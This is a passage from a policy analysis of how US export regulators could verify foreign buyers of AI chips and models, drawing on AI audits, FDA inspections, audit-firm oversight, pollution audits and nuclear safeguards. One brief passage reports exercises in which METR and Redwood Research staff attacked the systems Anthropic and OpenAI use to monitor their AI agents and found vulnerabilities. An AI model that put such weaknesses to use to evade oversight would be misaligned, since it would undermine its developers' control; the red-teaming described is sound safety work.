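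Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the restriction was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does such evaluations. Kessler added that the letter had not needed approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Nothing in this testimony suggests that anyone assessed the customers, which may be why the letter applied the same restriction to a Canadian law clerk and a Chinese intelligence officer.

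The legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat using software over a network as an export, whereas the letter treated access to a model as a controlled "release". A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

OpenAI said this kind of government process should not "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). But Kessler told the committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if companies don't follow the voluntary path, and Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that another official, Emil Michael, expects the government to use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". A foreign customer could therefore lose access because of a dispute between its supplier and the US government,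 regardless of the customer's own record.

### Model weights after the November rule

In November BIS removed the only standing license requirement written specifically for model weights. Holland & Knight identifies it as export classification 4E091, which the AI Diffusion Rule had created. The November rule also ended the approval program for trusted foreign data centers, so an operator can no longer be vetted once and then buy chips without separate licenses.

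BIS had not enforced the weights control since May 2025, so developers probably noticed little change. Oddly, the government has no general control on handing over weights, which nobody can recall, even though in June it used export controls on hosted models, which a developer can turn off. The government could still send a developer a letter about weights, but it would have to know about the deal first.

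Suppose an American developer wants to run a closed model in the Malaysian applicant's data center to give Southeast Asian customers faster service. The chips need a license, but no rule specific to weights requires the developer to ask BIS before copying the model onto them, so the developer has to judge the data center's security itself. It has a stronger motive than a chip seller to do so carefully, because a thief would take its most valuable asset, while a chip seller has already been paid when its chips disappear. The developer has less reason to worry about a customer who pays on time but uses the model for something BIS would forbid than it has to worry about theft.

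### Levels of access to a developer

A developer may also be the applicant, or the applicant's main customer. For example, before the Singapore developer rents 1,000 of the Malaysian company's chips, someone should find out whether the developer is training models for a client in Shenzhen and whether it could protect its own weights from theft.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. The levels are meant for safety audits, but they differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust, which a regulator also has to decide.

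| Level | What the auditor gets | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several weeks of testing through an interface, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in the paperwork | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months with internal records, sample logs and staff from several departments | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
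| AAL-3 | Years of full access to models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by independent teams, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections of buildings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

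In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. This is a problem for export controls because AAL-1 and AAL-2, the levels auditors can carry out now, are good at finding mistakes, but the applicant BIS most needs to stop is one that lies. An AAL-1 audit of the Singapore developer could show what its model can do, but would probably not uncover a client the developer wanted to hide.

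Records from outside the company can help a regulator check what a developer reports. The data center's usage records give an estimate of how much computing the developer did. If the developer's internal logs account for only half of that, the auditor can ask what the rest was used for. The developer could falsify its logs to match, but it would then have to invent a training run and produce results from it.

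### What auditors have learned at each level

The best public evidence on how access changes an auditor's conclusions comes from work at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both organizations are American, and Anthropic invited the scrutiny, so a reluctant foreign developer would be harder to audit.

Published documents can be accurate and still mislead. In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe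 from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A company's internal evidence also needs testing. Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample and its wording, and because it is hard to get well-judged answers to such questions. A regulator that sent the Singapore developer a questionnaire would face the same difficulty, even if everyone answered honestly.

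Interface tests concern one model at a time, while working inside a company can reveal weaknesses in how it operates. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in March 2026 in which a METR employee attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In another three-week exercise, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. A description of either system would probably not have revealed these problems.

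METR's longest assessment at Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

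The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. Internal scores for unreleased models made that argument untenable. METR acknowledged that its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. If the evaluators had stopped after the first documents, they might have published a different conclusion with equal confidence.

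### Redaction and its limits

The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the missing parts.

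In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one to showing it to a regulator that can keep secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving some regulators the full report. A Singapore developer might still hesitate to send its training methods to a U.S. agency, because it competes with U.S. companies. An auditor whom both sides accept could read the records in Singapore and send BIS only the findings that bear on the license.

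Redaction is a smaller problem for a regulator than limits on what the auditor sees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and partway through the audit it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. In an export case, the withheld material might be the records showing which client a training run was for. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. BIS already does this with sellers whose data center customers won't answer questions.

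In an earlier METR pilot with several developers, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participant could also withdraw without the public knowing, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed for robust accountability. A license applicant should not be able to withdraw in secret, because BIS would want to know about the withdrawal.

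Auditors depend on the companies they audit, too. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it recognized that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Evaluators who work alongside staff for months will learn more than visitors do, but they may also find it harder to write something that embarrasses the staff.

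### The European Union's powers over foreign developers

The EU AI Act lets a regulator check a foreign developer's documents without visiting. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and supplies them to the EU's AI Office on request. If the representative believes the developer is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

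The European Commission can demand further information under Article 91. If that isn't enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can order a developer to withdraw its model from the EU market.

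The developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

These powers would apply to the Singapore developer only if it wanted European customers, and they mostly concern the model. They don't require the developer to reveal its ultimate parent or the clients it trains models for. The stricter duties generally start at 10^25 training operations, which the Malaysian applicant's 4,000 H200s would take about 75 days to perform at 40 percent of peak speed. Above that level, the developer must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Articles 91 and 92 give the Commission no power to enter a building in Singapore, so it would have to judge the site's physical security from documents.

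### Questions that still need a visit

Physical security is the clearest reason to visit in person. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector would want to know who can enter the server room at night, whether a machine there accepts an unapproved drive and what happens to a contractor's badge when the contract ends. A written policy will have good answers to all of these, but trying a door with an expired badge is a better test. The developer shouldn't know beforehand which door the inspector will try.

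Hidden links to a military are harder to find. A regulator can begin with research grants, joint laboratories, published papers and the ownership records of clients. An auditor can also interview engineers in person and separately, choosing them from the payroll instead of from a list the managers provide. The auditor can then compare what they describe with the records of computing use. An engineer who has spent six months on a project that appears in no contract may mention it without realizing it matters. Others may know what the project is and be afraid to talk, so they need a way to contact the auditor later, away from the office.

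Even so, a visit may miss the link. US intelligence officials reportedly suspected Alice Huang of Megaspeed of being a Chinese spy (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Whether or not they are right, a private auditor can't do intelligence work, and a seller of chips or models may never be allowed to see its results.

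## Evidence from medicines, company audits, pollution control and nuclear safeguards

BIS publishes how many visits it makes, but not how many problems those visits uncovered that documents or remote checks had missed. Some other regulators have better evidence, because they had to replace one method with another or tested two versions of a check side by side. They were checking drug factories, audit firms, textile plants and uranium, so their numbers don't carry over to AI chips, but companies seeking AI chips could mislead regulators in several of the same ways.

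### Drug factories during the pandemic

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines for the American market, and 58 percent of those factories are abroad. Before approving a drug, the FDA may send investigators to check that the data in the application are genuine and that the factory can make the drug as promised. This preapproval inspection closely resembles a pre-access audit.

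In March 2020 the pandemic forced the FDA to pause most visits. Foreign drug inspections fell from 977 in fiscal 2019 to 59 in fiscal 2021, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The FDA relied more on two remote methods. It could demand records, which a 2012 law requires factories to supply, or ask a factory to join a live video session with screen sharing.

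The FDA often reviewed records in place of a visit but rarely used video evaluations. Before the pandemic, it had requested records for this purpose from only 10 factories, all in places with travel warnings. In fiscal 2021, it made nearly 600 such reviews. It held only nine video evaluations in three years, all with foreign factories and all connected to an application for approval.

Records requests worked well when the FDA had one specific question for many companies. In 2020 it found hand sanitizers contaminated with substances such as methanol, which is toxic, and sent about 700 requests asking manufacturers to show that they tested for contaminants. The agency made only 365 drug inspections in total in fiscal 2021, so it could not have visited them all. Companies that didn't answer or answered inadequately received warning letters or had their products stopped at the border.

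BIS could do the same with foreign data centers by asking each one for its chips' serial numbers and a year of electricity bills, then visiting those that don't answer. But the penalties GAO describes were for missing and inadequate answers, so those earlier requests, like the November rule, may not have caught convincing false answers.

The requests also brought in many useless records. All six industry groups GAO interviewed said companies had trouble understanding what the FDA wanted, and three said companies might send a large volume of records in the hope of including the right ones. Three of the ten investigators GAO interviewed said they had received the wrong documents. BIS would need to name each record it requested and say what it was for.

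### Who holds the camera

A more basic weakness of video was that factory staff controlled the camera, so investigators couldn't be sure they had seen the whole operation. Thick walls and machinery interfered with the Wi-Fi, and FDA staff had to work through the night to match business hours in Asia. Two foreign regulators told GAO that they couldn't see gestures and other physical signs that an employee might be nervous.

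A data center should have fewer connection problems than a drug factory, but its staff would still choose what the camera shows. The FDA couldn't penalize a factory for refusing to point the camera at a particular machine, though it could have penalized the factory for stopping an investigator from photographing the machine in person. BIS has more leverage over the Malaysian applicant because it can refuse the license or make later video checks a condition of it.

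FDA officials said a remote assessment takes investigators about as long as an inspection, so it saves only the travel. All ten investigators preferred visits except in limited cases, such as an application from a factory with a good record. The ten were not a representative sample, and investigators may overvalue inspections because inspecting is their job. The behavior of foreign regulators is stronger evidence. Six of the seven that GAO interviewed used live video during the pandemic, and all six cut back its use when they could travel again.

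GAO's evidence consists of counts and interviews, so it does not measure how many defects video inspections miss. Measuring that would require one team to examine a set of factories remotely while another visited the same factories.

The FDA has also tried collaborative hybrid inspections, in which one country's regulator visits the site while others join by video. It had taken part in two by May 2024. This method would suit the applicant's case well. A Malaysian official could carry the camera through the applicant's hall while BIS specialists in Washington chose which servers to open, so the applicant would not control what the camera showed or which servers were inspected.

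BIS could go further and accept a Malaysian inspection in place of its own. In fiscal 2023 the FDA substituted almost 200 European inspection reports for its own visits, but only after formally assessing the European regulators. The FDA once received a three-page report from a regulator outside Europe that had too little detail to use. A letter from a foreign ministry saying that it had visited a data center and found nothing wrong would have the same problem.

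### The FDA's 2025 guidance

The FDA decided to keep remote checks after the pandemic. Its *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) covers requests for records "in advance of or in lieu of an inspection" and voluntary video sessions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Final Guidance Addressing Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) explains that the FDA does not count a remote assessment as an inspection, but may use it to decide whether to inspect, to prepare for an inspection or to follow up on one.

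The FDA must state in each request whether it is mandatory. It may penalize a company that refuses a mandatory request, but it doesn't intend to do so solely because a company declines a voluntary one. BIS would benefit from a similar distinction. Data center owners would then know that declining an optional video tour doesn't break a license condition but withholding serial numbers does.

The FDA generally doesn't intend to record video and screen-sharing sessions, which may reassure a drug company worried about its trade secrets. Not recording would be a mistake in a chip inspection, because BIS would need the recording, like the photographs from its visits, to check serial numbers later.

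### Warning the factory

For years the FDA almost always inspected American drug factories without notice but generally told foreign ones in advance, up to 12 weeks ahead, according to CIDRAP's *New report highlights weak FDA oversight of foreign firms making medications*. GAO told Congress that the advance notice may have given foreign factories time to fix problems before investigators arrived.

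When the FDA said in May 2025 that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories, it reported that it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, despite giving foreign factories advance notice. This comparison can't show what difference notice makes, because foreign factories might have had more problems even if the FDA had treated all factories alike.

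A pilot program that began in India and China in March 2022 should eventually give a better answer. The FDA is comparing announced inspections, which come with at least eight weeks' notice, to unannounced ones, which come with 72 hours' notice or less, sometimes under an hour. By May 2024 it had begun 94 unannounced and 20 announced inspections in India, and 16 unannounced and 12 announced in China, toward a goal of about 250 of each kind. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged* reports that the agency was still evaluating interim results in January 2025.

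The FDA has expanded unannounced inspections without waiting for the final results. *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, by FDA officials Miller and Zeta, reports that unannounced visits rose from 47 percent of the India office's inspections in fiscal 2025 to 87 percent in the first part of fiscal 2026. The China office's share rose from 19 to 61 percent. The officials call such visits a more effective way to assess a factory's true quality. Their claim is plausible but so far rests on the FDA's experience rather than a published comparison.

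Surprise visits cost more than announced ones. The FDA sends two investigators for safety, where it had usually sent one. In the pilot's first phase in India, investigators found that one factory had gone out of business and another wasn't ready for inspection, so they went to other factories the next day. BIS would find it useful to learn that an applicant had closed.

Visits are also hard to keep secret. Chemjobber (2019) quotes a New York Times extract from Katherine Eban's book about an earlier FDA program in India. In January 2014, investigators planned to arrive unannounced at a factory on a Monday, but went on Sunday instead because they feared its managers had heard about the visit. In its 2025 announcement, the FDA also promised clearer rules for investigators on refusing hotels and transport arranged by the companies they inspect. If a BIS officer let the Malaysian applicant send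 a car, the applicant would know when to expect the inspection.

### Audit firms in China

A visit can also show whether somebody else did the checking properly. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish accounts that an outside firm has audited, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those audit firms. Its inspectors mainly examine the working papers, which record what the auditors tested and the evidence they obtained.

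For more than a decade, Chinese authorities denied the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) full access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Investors could read the auditors' signed opinions, but the PCAOB couldn't check whether the work behind them was sound. In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, under which companies audited by these firms could be removed from US exchanges if this continued.

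An August 2022 agreement between the two sides let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete working papers and interview the firms' staff. The access spared about 200 companies from possible delisting, according to Rappler (2023). In December 2022 the PCAOB confirmed that its inspectors had received complete access, but warned in a statement quoted by Going Concern that this was not "a clean bill of health".

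In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it had reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Both firms belong to global accounting networks, and in the previous year they had audited 40 percent, by market share, of the China-based US-listed companies that used mainland or Hong Kong auditors. The sample included state-controlled companies and others in sensitive industries, which China had previously put off limits, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems in Chinese and Hong Kong*.

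A serious deficiency here means that the auditors didn't gather enough evidence to support their opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. Eight audits are too few to give a reliable rate, and the PCAOB said it had found similar problems in first inspections in other countries, so the results don't show that Chinese auditors were unusually bad. But investors could not distinguish the opinions from the seven deficient audits from well-supported ones, which shows how little a reader can learn from a signed opinion.

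CFO Dive reported that the PCAOB expected to extend its inspections to firms with 99 percent of that market by the end of 2023. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland China and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million for failing to stop employees from sharing answers on internal training tests, a failure that an audit opinion could not have revealed either.

If an independent auditor confirmed the Malaysian applicant's written statements, BIS would be in the same position as an American investor before 2022. It would need to know how many servers the auditor had examined, who had chosen them and whether any were running. BIS could require access to the auditor's working papers as a condition of the license.

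The American threat worked because the Chinese companies wanted to keep their listings. BIS has similar leverage only until the chips ship.

### Who pays the auditor

The best experimental evidence on auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons.

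The state certified auditors and could remove those who submitted false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on 473 plants over two years. They randomly put about half the plants under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

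- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, whatever the report said.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The engineers also repeated measurements at some plants under the old rules, which let the researchers compare the honesty of both groups.

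| Measure | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid from the fund |
|---|---|---|
| False reports that a reading met the legal limit | 29 percent of readings | About 5 percent |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just under the limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Engineers' soot and dust readings just under the limit | 19 percent | 14 percent |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors seem to have favored numbers in this range because they were legal without being suspiciously good. Some auditors probably hadn't measured anything, because plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than the estimated cost of collecting and analyzing the samples.

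The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution where the fund paid them. So the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. The fall was largest at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. Part of the estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of those readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

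Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't say how much of the effect came from the central fund alone. They expected the parts to depend on each other. A fixed fee does little if the plant can still pick a lenient auditor, and the plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, though the researchers didn't test this with a separate control group.

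The old rules had already required visits, but the regulator couldn't use the resulting numbers. Who chooses and pays the inspector can therefore matter as much as whether anyone visits. Like the auditors in Gujarat, the "friendly" auditor alleged in the Supermicro case had an incentive to please the companies that could hire him again.

BIS could adapt the scheme without hiring many more officers. Sellers would pay into a fund, which would randomly assign an approved auditor to each foreign data center. At $300,000 per server, the Malaysian applicant's 500 servers would cost $150 million, so a levy of 0.1 percent would provide $150,000 for the audit. If private auditors made 200 visits a year, BIS officers would need to repeat 40 of them to match Gujarat's 20 percent recheck rate. This would be a small addition to the more than 1,800 checks they already make.

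Repeat visits should work even better for chips than for pollution. Pollution varies from day to day, so an auditor in Gujarat could blame chance for a low reading, but a chip's identity stays the same. If an auditor recorded 80 genuine chips in ten servers and an officer found replicas in the same racks a week later, the company would have to show the officer the genuine chips or a record of where they went.

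The bonus should also reward agreement with the second measurement, as it did in Gujarat, because an auditor who earned a bonus for each violation would have a reason to invent them.

More visits would not necessarily help if BIS chose the wrong sites. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a related experiment that doubled the inspection rate at some Gujarat plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest and might visit some of them ten times a year. Using a model of the regulator's decisions, the researchers estimated that the visits it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. BIS can expect a similar benefit only if its specialists know which buyers are risky, and the Inspector General found that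 they had not assessed this for their regions.

### Uranium between visits

Even an honest, well-chosen inspector can observe a site only during the visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has spent decades working out how to monitor material after inspectors leave.

It begins with documents. A country declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and each facility records what enters and leaves. Inspectors can then compare the records with what they find:

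missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

BIS could use the same calculation for chips. Suppose the applicant received 4,000 H200s and returned 18 faulty ones to the supplier during the first year. It should have 3,982 left. If an officer counted 3,962, the applicant would have to account for the missing 20. The result would be clearer than for uranium, which inspectors have to weigh and sample with some measurement error.

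After counting nuclear material, IAEA inspectors can seal the containers and leave cameras running, and some equipment sends its data remotely. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact and the footage is complete, inspectors don't have to measure everything again on the next visit. According to an IAEA publication, inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

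Seals would be less convenient in a data center because technicians have to open servers for repairs. A signed reply from a chip could partly replace a seal. But neither would show who was using the chips, whereas nobody can use uranium while its container stays sealed.

Checking declared material closely doesn't reveal what a country has left out of its declaration. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret enrichment program in places they didn't inspect. The agency later gained wider rights in countries that accept the Additional Protocol. These include complementary access, which lets inspectors enter a location within 24 hours, sometimes with only two hours' notice. The IAEA made 183 such visits among its 3,011 field verifications in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities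 in 2018*.

BIS faces the same limit with a company that owns several data centers. An officer could find every declared chip in Kuala Lumpur and never learn about a second data hall in Johor. To find it, BIS would need supplier records, customs entries or satellite images, and permission to follow them up quickly. Treaties give the IAEA this right, while BIS officers depend on each host government's cooperation.

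The IAEA also has far more staff relative to its number of visits. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 sites, with a core group of about 275 inspectors. That is roughly 11 verifications per inspector, compared with about 147 end-use checks for each BIS officer abroad. The IAEA can therefore spend much longer at each site, although its measurements are also more complicated.

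Recent events in Iran show how much nuclear safeguards depend on site visits. After attacks on Iranian facilities in 2025, the IAEA (2025) asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and new design information for the damaged sites. In February 2026 the agency halted all verification in the country because of the military conflict. By early June it had made one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, and none at Iran's other declared facilities, according to the IAEA (2026). Until inspectors return, the agency can't confirm what Iran reports about the uranium at those facilities, because satellite images can't show how much material is inside a building.

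AI chips have one advantage over uranium in such a situation, because they can respond to signals. If the Malaysian government suspended BIS visits, chips that were already connected could keep replying to landmark servers. A government hostile enough to stop the visits might also block the signals, but BIS would at least know when the replies had stopped.

### Protecting secrets during a visit

Nuclear companies have valuable secrets too, especially the design of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a country keep particularly sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors can read and reread it. An auditor who read the Singapore developer's training records in Singapore would work under much the same arrangement.

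The Additional Protocol provides for "managed access". A country may hide commercially sensitive information from inspectors, for instance by covering equipment or switching off screens, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question that prompted the visit. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge technology agreed on a similar arrangement for enrichment plants. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls within about two hours of asking, under rules that protected the machines' design.

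The applicant could protect its customers in a similar way. To confirm that ten servers are genuine, an officer needs to see the hardware and read the chips' identities, but doesn't need to see the customers' code or data. The applicant could move the customers' work to other servers before the officer connects any equipment. It should do this only after the officer has chosen the ten, and the officer should stay with those servers during the move. Otherwise, a company could claim secrecy to gain time to swap the hardware.

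## Calculating when a visit is worth its cost

BIS can't visit every applicant, so it has to decide which ones justify a visit. A simple calculation can help by comparing the harm a visit is likely to prevent with the visit's cost and the burden on honest applicants who have to wait for it or who fail it by mistake.

### The rule

Suppose an applicant has passed a review of its documents and BIS will refuse it if it fails a visit. The decision then depends on six quantities:

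- p, the chance that the applicant will divert the chips
- H, the harm if it does
- d, the chance that a visit catches a diverter
- a, the chance that a visit wrongly fails an honest applicant
- L, the loss from turning away an honest applicant
- c, the cost of the visit, including delay

BIS should add the visit when

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × a × L

The left side is the harm the visit is expected to prevent, and the right side is the cost of the visit plus the expected cost of false alarms.

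### Two checks on 2,000 applicants

In a hypothetical example, 2,000 companies apply for chips, and 100 of them, or 5 percent, intend to divert the chips. A document review passes 60 percent of the diverters and 95 percent of the honest applicants. BIS then visits everyone who passed. The visits pass 97 percent of the remaining honest applicants, but the number of diverters who pass depends on how well they can fool the inspectors.

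| Stage | Diverters left | Honest applicants left | Diverters as a share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 1,900 | 5.0% |
| After documents | 60 | 1,805 | 3.2% |
| After a visit that passes 30% of the remaining diverters | 18 | 1,751 | 1.0% |
| After a visit that passes 80% of them | 48 | 1,751 | 2.7% |

Even the better visit finds only one diverter for every 44 companies visited. It fails 54 honest companies and 42 diverters. Most of the companies that fail are honest because honest applicants greatly outnumber diverters, and the same would happen with any reasonably good check on a rare offense. BIS should usually follow a failed visit with a closer look before it refuses the license, since the closer look would cost much less than losing a sale to an honest company.

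### When one deception defeats both checks

The last two rows of the table differ only in how often companies fool the officer during the visit. The weaker visit might be just as thorough but would still do badly if the companies that forged convincing documents also prepared their premises. The false leases and dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case, for instance, supported the same story.

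The document check makes this more likely because it removes the careless diverters first. Suppose 43 of the 100 diverters are careful enough to pass every check, while the other 57 have a 30 percent chance of passing each one. All 43 careful diverters and about 17 of the others would pass the document check, leaving 60. The same 43 and about five of the 17 would then pass the visit, leaving 48. The visit would therefore catch only 20 percent of the diverters who had passed the document check, compared with 40 percent if BIS had visited all 100.

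A second check therefore adds most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Asking to see the original lease adds little, since whoever forged the copy can forge the original. The same person would find it harder to fake the electricity company's answer to a phone call or a signed reply from a chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe a nuclear monitoring system that applies this principle by combining cameras with laser scanners around the guarded items. A fake video feed alone wouldn't defeat it, because the scanners would still register movement.

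### Putting money into the rule

Suppose, again with invented figures, that visiting the Malaysian applicant costs BIS $50,000, that the resulting two-week delay to the sale costs the companies involved $1 million, and that turning the applicant away by mistake would cost $20 million. With a 3.2 percent chance of diversion and a visit that catches 70 percent of diverters, the visit is worthwhile if diversion would do more than about $72 million of harm, roughly half the price of the applicant's servers. If the visit catches only 20 percent, the harm has to exceed about $253 million.

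Most of the cost comes from delay and false alarms, and both grow with the size of the order. If these costs are proportional to the number of chips and each diverted chip does $50,000 of harm, the better visit is worth its cost on orders of more than about 70 chips. The weaker visit is never worth its cost, because each additional chip adds more to the cost of delay and false alarms than to the harm prevented.

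BIS can also use the documents to sort applicants by risk. Suppose 400 of the 1,865 applicants who passed have some warning sign, such as a recently founded parent company, and this group includes 40 of the 60 remaining diverters. Visiting one of the 400 is worthwhile if diversion would do more than $23 million of harm, compared with $172 million for the others. If the harm is $100 million, BIS should visit only the 400. It would find 28 of the 42 diverters that visiting everyone would find, with about a fifth of the visits. Avellar and Grunewald similarly recommend running delay checks continuously, using video sessions for periodic confirmation and sending officers in person when the export is risky or something looks wrong.

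With so few officers, BIS may not have time for every visit that passes the rule. If so, it should start with the visits that prevent the most expected harm per day of officer time. In its May 2026 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary number would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets itself annual targets for these checks. BIS is right that a quota can encourage hasty visits, but unless it estimates how many checks it needs, it can't show that eleven officers are too few.

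### Deterring diverters

The calculation so far treats the number of diverters as fixed. But if companies expect visits, some will decide not to divert, and the visits will have prevented harm without finding anything.

Suppose a company would gain G from a successful diversion and would face a penalty F if an inspector caught it before it got the chips. BIS inspects a share q of such companies, and each inspection catches a diverter with probability d. The company's chance of getting caught is q × d, so on average diversion earns it

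(1 − q × d) × G − q × d × F

An honest company earns nothing from diversion and pays no penalty. The threat of inspection therefore deters the company when this amount is below zero, which happens when

q × d > G ÷ (G + F)

If the gain is 50 and the penalty is 100, the chance of getting caught has to exceed one-third to deter a violation. If inspections detect 70 percent of violations, BIS would have to inspect about 48 percent of these companies. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for a country tempted to break an arms control treaty.

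Inspecting more applicants deters less when each visit is less likely to catch a diverter. If visits caught only 20 percent of diverters, inspecting every applicant would not deter a company with these payoffs unless BIS also raised the penalty above 200.

In theory, higher penalties reduce the number of visits needed. If the penalty were 1,000 instead of 100, BIS would have to inspect only about 7 percent of companies. But a front company with no assets, run by people whom American prosecutors can't reach, may never pay. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the company pays the original penalty of 100, its expected penalty is 20, and even inspecting every company would not quite be enough to deter it.

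A company caught after the chips have reached China may pay the penalty but keep the gain. The chance of getting caught must then exceed G ÷ F, or 50 percent in this example, and BIS would have to inspect 71 percent of such companies instead of 48 percent.

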